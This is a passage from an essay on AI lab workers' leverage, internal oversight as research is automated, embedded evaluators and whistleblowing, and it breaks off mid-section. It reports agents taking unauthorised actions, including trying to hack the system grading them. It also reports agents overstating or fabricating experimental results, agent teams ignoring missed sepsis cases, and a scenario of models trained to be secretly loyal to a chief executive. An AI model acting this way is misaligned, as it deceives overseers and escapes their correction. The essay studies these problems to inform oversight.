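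Bad publicity seems to have worked within weeks after months of meetings had failed, although Google can give up a ban on criticism much more easily than a Pentagon contract.

### A statement that the bosses signed too

The largest joint action by staff of rival labs was *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026 that made no demand of the staff's employers. It warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and argued that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

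SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. The statement's page lists 1,171, and the total later passed 1,300. The signers include Dario Amodei and other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, which is a more limited request than some headlines suggested. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

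ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, quotes supportive replies to the statement from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. Altman said the industry might have to pace itself so that society could adapt.

Executives who sign a petition alongside their staff are not giving in to staff pressure. Leverage over one employer would not have solved the problem anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that no lab can risk slowing down alone. Staff would therefore need to act at every serious competitor, including those in China, or persuade governments to require them all to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* takes the second approach.

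It had changed little by early September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to growing concern among staff, while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions. These incidents, which included a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, probably mattered more than the staff's concern. OpenAI had already shut down a training service on 20 July, eight days before the statement appeared. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

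### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Staff have also tried to influence the labs by leaving and explaining why. In February 2026 the departing head of Anthropic's safeguards research warned that "the world is in peril", and a researcher leaving OpenAI warned that the company's technology could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knew how to prevent, according to CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026).

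Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 7 September reached far more people. He had spent three years researching how to train models, mostly at OpenAI, and wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were locked in a race to get there first. Slashdot reports that his post got more than 170 million views within ten days.

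Colleagues who had kept their jobs then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. CNN reported that dozens of other people in the industry supported Coxon. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the race would lead it to do so.

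Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Altman and Elon Musk agreed in principle to Amodei's proposal to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies. Neither response slows AI companies down, and Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing in November.

People listened to Coxon because he had seen the work from inside and had given up shares to talk about it, and because senior colleagues confirmed what he said. His influence had little to do with v or T, since Anthropic could easily do without someone who had been there for four months. This kind of influence could survive for a while after staff become replaceable, but it needs insiders who still know what their lab is doing. Coxon did not feel powerful, and said he had resigned partly out of hopelessness.

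### Is leverage near its peak?

Lovely argued in May that AI workers should use their leverage soon because their own work is destroying it. They are now among the hardest workers in the world to replace, and labs pay them accordingly. If they automate AI research, labs will be able to replace them with chips. Researchers told CNN much the same about their bargaining power in September. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union before the company can say that researchers are replaceable too.

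The claim is that researchers' leverage will eventually collapse and that it will start falling soon. The first prediction follows if AI learns to do everything that researchers do, but the second is much less certain. In the example at the start of this section, leverage was greatest just before it vanished. The Brookings commentary predicted that the power of AI talent would keep growing as the technology became more powerful. It and Lovely could both be right if leverage grows first and collapses later.

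Researchers' power depends most on how long labs still need people for the last tasks. If labs still need them to set priorities and fix the hardest bugs ten years from now, researchers may become more powerful for most of a decade. Researchers may have little more than a year if OpenAI gets its automated researcher by March 2028. Lovely thinks full automation will take longer than the most optimistic forecasts suggest.

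Even if such bottlenecks last, they may give power to only a few people. Suppose only 50 researchers at a lab of 5,000 people can do the last necessary tasks. They could organise easily, but the lab could also buy their loyalty cheaply. Paying each of the 50 an extra $20m would cost $1bn, compared with $100bn for all 5,000. The other 4,950 would have no leverage unless the 50 chose to act for them.

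A more basic objection is that staff have little leverage to lose. Companies ignored the letters on military use, and Google dismissed people who protested in 2024. But the letters did the companies almost no harm, so their failure is weak evidence about what a strike would achieve. OpenAI's staff threatened to do much more damage and won within days. Liguori thinks the labs could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models. Researchers at frontier labs have never gone on strike, so nobody knows how long a lab could keep operating without them.

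Getting enough people to join may be the bigger problem. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% in other industries. Lab staff also disagree about what to demand. A DeepMind organiser told Steinhorn that Americans worry more about human extinction than about military contracts. The organiser also thought people at Anthropic had too much faith in Amodei to organise, though some there have begun to consider it. Other staff don't want a union or believe their own lab should win the race. These divisions matter more as agents improve, because in the example a walkout by half the staff loses its effect long before a walkout by everyone does.

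If leverage is temporary, staff should be careful about accepting promises in return for it. DeepMind's founders had a lot of leverage when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. According to Lovely, Google agreed that the military would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any human-level AI the company built. The board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay for them and their staff, and they stayed. By 2026 Google was selling AI to the Pentagon.

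The founders had the most leverage before the sale, but most of what they asked for was due years later. Lab staff who win a promise about how their employer will use automated researchers would face the same problem, because the employer would have to keep the promise when it no longer needed them. The New York printers solved this by getting their guarantees in a contract that a union could enforce. Staff could also ask for an outside inspector or a law, neither of which depends on their being hard to replace.

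### Demands that leave out jobs

Unlike the dockers and printers, lab staff have almost never acted together to protect their own jobs. They have campaigned over military contracts, the dismissal of a chief executive, the right to speak and the pace of AI development. DeepMind's organisers expect automation to weaken them, but they treat this as a reason to hurry and have not asked for job guarantees. British law would entitle their union to negotiate over pay, though they have hardly complained about pay.

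High pay and shares explain some of this, since many staff could afford to lose their jobs. Many also seem to regard unemployment as minor compared with the danger they see. Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than about automating any other. But in the interviews he conducted with colleagues, the most frequent concerns were that power would become concentrated and that AI progress would accelerate in secret. When asked whether mass unemployment was the more pressing threat, Coxon replied that it would be "a brief preliminary to deadly superintelligence."

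Staff may also keep quiet about jobs so that people will believe their warnings. A letter that asked for both a slowdown and job guarantees would invite the same suspicion the pilots' union faced over the third crew member, that its safety warnings were a way to protect jobs.

The nearest exception is a petition from 4,500 Google employees, which union leaders delivered to Pichai in July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The signatories came from across the company, and most were probably not AI researchers. They asked for guaranteed severance, the option of taking it as paid leave, and an end to performance quotas. At Meta, too, some of the people who petitioned against having their work recorded feared that the recordings would help to replace them.

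Google's petitioners asked for guaranteed severance during a wave of layoffs across the industry. Severance would make a layoff less painful but would not prevent it. The West Coast dockers made a similar bargain in 1960, but they could still close every port on the coast, and Google's petitioners have no comparable threat.

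## Internal oversight with fewer people doing the research

Researchers check a lab's work while they do it, mostly without thinking of this as oversight. They can notice a problem, understand it and refuse to go on. Suppose a researcher reads transcripts of a new model's safety tests and sees that the model's output sometimes includes a remark that this is probably a test. She realises that the model may not behave as well in ordinary use. Her manager wants to release it anyway, and she refuses to sign the safety report.

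Automation may remove these three checks at different times. A lab stops noticing some problems as soon as agents run the tests and nobody reads the transcripts, even if it still employs the same people. Understanding takes skill, which probably fades more slowly, though new staff may never acquire it. Refusing works as long as the lab can't finish the job without the person who refuses.

### Printers who would not print

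British newspaper printers had this last kind of power and occasionally used it because of what a paper said. On the night of 2 May 1926, just before a general strike in support of coal miners, printers at the *Daily Mail* in London objected to a leading article, "For King and Country", which called the strike a revolutionary movement. The editor, Thomas Marlowe, would not change it, so they refused to print the paper. Ministers, who were negotiating with union leaders that night, broke off the talks and cited the printers' interference with the press as one reason, although the union leaders had not ordered it. Some ministers had already wanted to end the talks, so the refusal may have been mainly a pretext.

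In May 1984, during another miners' strike, *The Sun* planned a front page with a photograph of the miners' leader, Arthur Scargill, appearing to give a Nazi salute, under the headline "Mine Führer". Production staff refused to handle the photograph or the headline, so the paper published the issue without them and explained why to its readers.

Supporters saw these refusals as a check on owners, because a few rich men decided what millions of people read and hardly anyone else could stop them from printing a smear. Critics called it censorship, since nobody had elected the printers, readers never got to judge the article, and the printers could have used the same power to keep out a true story that embarrassed a union. Both sides had a point, because people with a veto can block whatever they dislike, whether or not they are right. The 1984 refusal seems easier to defend than the 1926 one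 because readers still got a newspaper and an explanation.

The printers had no legal right to refuse a page. They could do it only because they ran the machines, and at Rupert Murdoch's papers they lost that power along with their jobs when production moved to Wapping in 1986. Nobody ever settled the argument over whether they should have had it, and Parliament didn't have to decide whether the check was worth keeping in some other form.

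A researcher at an AI lab who refuses to run a training method she thinks is dangerous may be preventing a disaster, or she may be imposing her own views on the company and its customers. Either way, she can no longer block the method by refusing once an AI agent can run it instead.

### Leaders who no longer need consent

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to whole governments in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Even a dictator, they argue, needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can all refuse an order. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader would no longer need anyone's consent. They think the heads of AI projects are among the people most likely to be able to exploit this, and describe how it might happen:

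1. A lab replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for stricter ethical limits, but managers say these would harm productivity.
2. The chief executive tells the system to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
3. Those models pass the loyalty on to the models they design.
4. The armed forces eventually buy the models, which pass their security tests and later help him to seize power.

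At a lab with human engineers, the second step would be very risky. Suppose the work needed 100 engineers, each with an independent 2% chance of refusing and exposing the plan. The chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If agents cut the number of people to five, that chance would fall to about 10%. A careful plotter would pick loyal people, so the real chances would be lower, but finding five loyal people is much easier than finding 100.

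The argument assumes AI far more capable than any in April 2025, better than top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategic planning. Most of the scenarios would also require governments or armies to rely on it. Labs have automated a good deal of research since then, but people still set priorities and approve important steps, so a chief executive couldn't yet do this alone.

The check that would disappear may also be weaker than it seems, as workers who admire their leader may not restrain him much. Soldiers have taken part in many coups, and OpenAI's staff used their collective power in 2023 to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

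AI systems might even refuse more reliably than people. A leader who asks 100 engineers to do something wrong may find a few who will, but 100 copies of a model trained to refuse would probably all refuse. Davidson and his co-authors accept that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default and that there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But whoever controls the training can change every copy at once. Protection would then depend less on the consciences of many employees and more on who can secretly alter the training process.

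Their remedies mostly target that process. They want developers to train models to refuse requests to help with a coup or insert secret loyalties, and to audit models, training data and code for such loyalties. They also want security that senior executives cannot bypass, and they want labs to share their most powerful systems with several independent groups so that no small group has them to itself. They think governments should write these rules into laws and contracts, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

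Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. It answers that he could not remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of service on his own, and that he might never consider a coup unless he saw a clear opportunity. These points are reasonable, but the lab would need to adopt most of the protections while its leaders still depend on other people, and an audit for secret loyalties is useful only if the auditors are good enough to find them.

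### Do people lose the skill to check?

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill when AI helps them comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI in some examinations to mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

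Before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than lost skill could explain the drop, though. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The centres performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including 734 with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Patients may also have differed, although a drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, so patients or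 working conditions had probably changed as well.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen. That would be less worrying, because a doctor could probably reverse the habit quickly once she knew about it. To tell the two apart, a trial would need to remove the AI for several months and see whether detection recovered.

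In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial from Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether people learn less in the first place when they have AI help. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of them completed two short tasks with Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the correct code, and the others worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

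The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code, the skill a supervisor of agents needs most. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Scores seemed to depend on how engineers used the assistant. Those who let it write everything scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain the code or asked only about concepts scored 65% or more. The groups were small. Engineers also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more with any approach.

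The quiz came straight after the tasks and covered one library, so we don't know whether the gap would last or matter in a real job. The trial also tested only a chat assistant. Anthropic expected agents to have a bigger effect, since they leave the user less to do.

An earlier experiment with high-school students found much the same. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial in which some of nearly a thousand Turkish students could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. A version designed to give hints instead of answers mostly removed the harm. This study doesn't replicate the programming trial, but it makes that result more believable, and it suggests that a lab could protect its junior staff's learning by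 changing how its tools answer them.

None of these studies tested researchers who supervise agents, and a supervisor may not need every skill she used to have. Someone who can no longer write a training program from memory may still see that an experiment lacks a proper comparison. Anthropic staff have worried that supervising Claude takes skills they no longer practise. The evidence supports this worry more for beginners, who may never learn to find mistakes, than for experts, who may only need to practise again.

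### Reading the report instead of the work

Even experts can't notice problems in work they don't see. Researchers who run an experiment themselves see the failures as well as the success, but when an agent runs it, they often get a summary instead, and the agent chooses what to include.

An agent's summary of its experiments can mislead even if everything in it is true. Suppose an agent tries 20 changes to a training method, none of which has any effect. With the usual statistical threshold, each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the agent reports only the change that looked like an improvement, the reader sees a significant result and has no reason to doubt it. Anyone who opened the log and found 19 failures would doubt it.

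*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which AI models' reports overstated their results. The test asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Epoch could tell that the reports were too favourable because it could compare the results with the human technique, but a lab that asks an agent for something new has no existing solution to compare against.

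The test covered a single technique, so we can't infer from it how often agents exaggerate. Human researchers exaggerate too. Two newer models came closer to the human result, but they already had information about the technique, so the comparison isn't fair.

Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues found a related fault in a system based on Claude Opus 4.8, which reviewed its own work too leniently. They gave it the research questions from two papers submitted to a major AI conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese-language article. The system also settled on a hypothesis too early and narrowed its claims until they meant very little. But it caught some of its own fabrications and did not cheat to get a better score, so an agent's account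 of its work isn't always worthless.

Reviewers can protect themselves by reading a random sample of the logs in full. They could also require an agent to record its planned tests before it starts, as medical researchers do with trials, and to list every run afterward. Both take time, and a lab that adopted agents to save researchers' time will be tempted to skip them.

### Teams in which nobody owns the problem

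Labs increasingly use agents in teams, which creates another way to miss a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

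No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and limiting costs. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if a program treated only 27 patients, all of them with sepsis, the average cost would be $1,445, which was above the cost goal.

Teams chose money more often than single agents did. In each team, a manager agent split the program into eight parts, one for each coder. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent, which meant about 16 more deaths among the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. This gap doesn't simply grow with ability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another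 task. A lab therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. Sometimes no agent ran the finished program on patient data, so none saw the missed cases. Other times an agent saw them but ignored them, explained them away or treated them as someone else's job. Labs usually want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, since agents that go beyond their instructions can do serious damage. But if every agent does this, there may be nobody responsible for the safety of the whole program.

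They then tried to repair the teams, with these results on the sepsis task:

| Change to the team | Effect on the safety gap |
|---|---|
| Reviewers check each part, or check it for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Every coder is told that it is personally responsible for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
| All agents share a group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
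| The manager writes a safety document first | Small and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder leads on safety and may change any file | Works well with three of the five models |
| A safety lead and a safety document together | Closes the gap reliably |

Giving one agent both the job and the authority to fix problems helped, whereas making everyone responsible made little difference.

The study is limited because all five models came from Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work, and one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. The experimenters also designed the conflict between cost and safety and treated a single agent's choice as the standard, so the results don't establish how many patients a hospital ought to treat. Still, the finding about reviewers suggests that a lab that has replaced human colleagues with agents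 can't assume that having agents check one another will restore the oversight those colleagues provided.

### Could AI reviewers do better than people?

Even when people did all of a lab's work, they never read most of it. AI reviewers can read every line of code and every log, at any hour, and don't get bored, so they could find far more problems than people do, even if they are worse at recognising a problem when they see it.

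Suppose a month's work contains 1,000 faults. A human reviewer has time to read 5% of the work and catches 60% of the faults in what she reads, so she finds 30. An AI reviewer reads everything but catches only 40% of the faults, so it finds 400. If the lab can use only one of them, it should choose the AI.

Adding more copies of the same AI may not help much. Suppose that 500 of the faults are ones the model can't recognise. The lab could run a thousand copies and still miss those 500. To find them, it would need a different model or a human reviewer. The reviewer should spend most of her time on work the AI has passed, so that the lab can learn what the AI misses.

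How well this works depends partly on what the reviewers can see. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer of research papers "cannot be trusted in isolation". It also reports that reviewers who also had the files behind a paper uncovered three kinds of failure. An AI that reads only another agent's report can be misled just as a person can.

AI can check whether code runs or a calculation is right, but it is weaker at judging work that has no clear test of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest tests of long and open-ended tasks, models tried to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So an AI reviewer might confirm that an agent ran a safety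 test correctly but miss that the test measured the wrong thing.

Agents may also try to influence whoever checks them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) recounts that during the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded their performance. A lab would have to keep its AI reviewers out of reach of the agents they check, and would be wise not to use the same model for both.

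Even a perfect reviewer would only list faults. Somebody has to decide which faults should stop a project, and a lab racing its competitors could tell its reviewer to flag fewer of them.

### Independent monitors inside the labs

The most developed plan for replacing some of the lost checks is to bring in people who don't work for the lab. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.

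Support came quickly. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, and Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted about the idea. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, links to all these posts and welcomes the companies' calls for outside evaluators. Companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker because an external auditor need not have the same access as an employee.

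The letter's signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, think a lab should not own its evaluators, give them other significant business or make their payment depend on what they find. They think it should let in several organisations with different expertise, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as its own senior risk staff. They also want evaluators to be able to speak to the board directly and publish their evidence. The lab could remove some of it, but only temporarily and for reasons such as security, privacy or trade secrets.

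As far as we know, Anthropic has done the most. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to spend at least $1bn on evaluation over five years. By mid-October, six METR employees had company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, is also working as an evaluator. It also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

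Accenture may have trouble meeting the letter's test of independence. It had already agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and to sell services built on it. An evaluator with that much business at stake may find it hard to publish damaging findings. METR is in a better position because it took no payment for its recent study of how AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR received only free use of the company's models.

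That study began in August, before the pledge, and gives some idea of what inside access can achieve. METR saw data that no outsider had seen and published its main conclusions freely. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind those conclusions on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. This may well be true, and the open letter would allow such redactions for a time. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had kept the right to disclose them.

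OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised. He hopes they are a first step towards the full commitment.

METR's study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, far too few to read everything that Anthropic's staff and agents produce. Evaluators will have to sample the work or use AI to read it, so they will face the same difficulties as the lab's own reviewers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that they start by assessing how the lab monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route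 for raising urgent concerns.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the field also has no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. Krywko (2026) points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models are changing faster than the methods for testing them. Some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). Critics could use those ties to dismiss an evaluator's warning, much as they could dismiss a pilot's warning because he wants to keep his job.

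Embedded evaluators can notice and understand some of what a lab's own staff used to, and they don't lose their jobs when agents take over the research. But they can't hold up a project by refusing to work on it, as a researcher whom the lab needs can, because the lab can train a model without them. Bank supervisors aren't needed to run a bank either, but they have the legal power to order it to stop a dangerous practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Until such a law exists, a lab that dislikes what its evaluators find can carry on with the project, and may be able to ask them to leave.

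## Whistleblowing with fewer human witnesses

When a lab ignores its evaluators or its staff, they can still tell somebody outside, even if it no longer needs them to train its next model. But for a report to change anything, six conditions have to hold:

1. Somebody sees the problem.
2. That person understands why it is dangerous or wrong.
3. They have evidence that others can check.
4. They have a channel, meaning a person or office that can act on the report.
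5. They have enough protection against dismissal, lawsuits or lost shares to risk using the channel.
6. Whoever receives the report believes it.

Automation mostly affects the first two conditions, while whistleblower laws mostly deal with the reporting channel and protection from retaliation. A law against retaliation doesn't help if only an AI agent read the worrying test result.

### From 50 witnesses to five

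Suppose n people see the same problem, and each would report it with probability p, independently of the others. They all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each witness independently has a 3% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 78% with 50 witnesses and 14% with five. For five witnesses to reach 78%, each would need a 26% chance of reporting, which is almost nine times as high.

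The 3% is only an assumption, and colleagues don't decide independently. They hear the same reassurances, fear the same managers and watch what happens to the first person who speaks. Suppose that half the time something frightens everyone into silence, and the rest of the time each person's p is 6%. The average is still 3%, but the results change:

| | 50 witnesses | 5 witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| At least one report, if people decide independently | 78% | 14% |
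| At least one report, if fear silences everyone half the time | 48% | 13% |
| At least two reports, if people decide independently | 44% | Under 1% |

When witnesses share the same fear, cutting their number from 50 to five lowers the chance that someone reports by less than the simple formula implies, because the 50 were never equivalent to 50 independent witnesses.

People also differ in how willing they are to speak. If 49 of the 50 each have a 2% chance of reporting and one stubborn person has a 52% chance, the chance of at least one report is 82%. Cutting the group to five lowers that to 56% if she stays and 10% if she goes. Managers choosing who stays may prefer people who don't make trouble, and someone like her may leave anyway, as Jacob Coxon did.

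The value of p can also change with the size of the group. Someone who knows that only four others have seen the problem can't assume somebody else will report it, so she may be more willing to speak. But she will also be much easier to identify.

The bottom row of the table matters for the sixth condition because a listener can dismiss one person as mistaken, bitter or worried about her job, and may wait for a second person to confirm the story. Senior colleagues confirmed Coxon's. With five witnesses, a second report is very unlikely unless the first encourages it.

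### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on how much insiders' reports matter comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In a 2007 draft, they credited employees with revealing 19% of the frauds. Industry regulators revealed 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the US stock market, only 6%.

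These shares cover only frauds that came to light, so they don't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet. About four in five of these frauds came out other than through employees, and regulators and journalists could still investigate a lab with no human witnesses left. But evaluators of AI are still working out what they should see, whereas an auditor of company accounts knows what to look for and has a legal right to see the books. Labs therefore probably depend more on insiders than other companies do.

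Official inspectors became more effective when the law required more of them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules after the energy company Enron collapsed. In the 2007 draft, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of cases before the act and slightly more than half after it. This is encouraging for the plan to put evaluators inside labs, provided a law eventually backs it.

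Dyck and colleagues found that employees who report fraud do not seem to gain much and "seem to lose from whistle blowing" (quoted in Business Ethics, 2010). The exception was employees who could sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep part of what they recovered. Dyck and colleagues wanted to extend such rewards. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC has since paid more than $2.2bn to 444 whistleblowers. It is harder to reward someone for reporting a dangerous AI model, because if the disaster hasn't happened, there is no money to recover and share.

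### What happened to people who spoke up at AI companies

In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Bullock and Arnold explain that the promise covered even criticism based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked about $2m. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, this was 85% of his family's net worth.

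OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. But the law still let companies propose such terms, and Google DeepMind's contracts later contained the lifetime ban on criticism that Sofia Liguori made public. The sums at stake have also grown. Under terms like OpenAI's, an employee with Anthropic's average holding of $44m would have had 22 times as much to lose as Kokotajlo did.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal.

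AIWI has since published case studies of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports. All six named whistleblowers raised their concerns inside the company first, then went outside, and in each case the company changed something. Several suffered serious consequences. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but he is still unemployed.

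The sample can't show how often speaking up works. AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70, using public sources, and didn't ask the companies for their side. A report that a manager kept from becoming public would not be on the list. The six also include people from Facebook, Microsoft and Tesla, whose complaints had little to do with AI research.

The 16 anonymous reports date from March 2025 to February 2026 and mostly concern AI companies, with six about OpenAI and five about Elon Musk's xAI. In one, insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its main models from months to days. Another was about OpenAI's security team, which had built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had access to information that had leaked to the press. A tool like this is most dangerous to a source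 when few people have seen the information. If 200 people opened a document, the company would still have many suspects, but if agents did most of the work and only five people opened it, the company would probably interview all five.

AIWI has also interviewed current and former lab staff, and says many didn't know about their company's reporting channels, or didn't understand or trust them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation are probably more distrustful than their colleagues, so we can't infer from these interviews how common the problem is.

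Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies discriminating. Other employees who can't tell which account is true may decide not to risk raising concerns themselves.

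A warning can fail even when it reaches the right people. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives, wanting to keep releases on schedule, dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing.

### What the law protects in December 2026

The main legal protections differ in whom they cover and what people may report:

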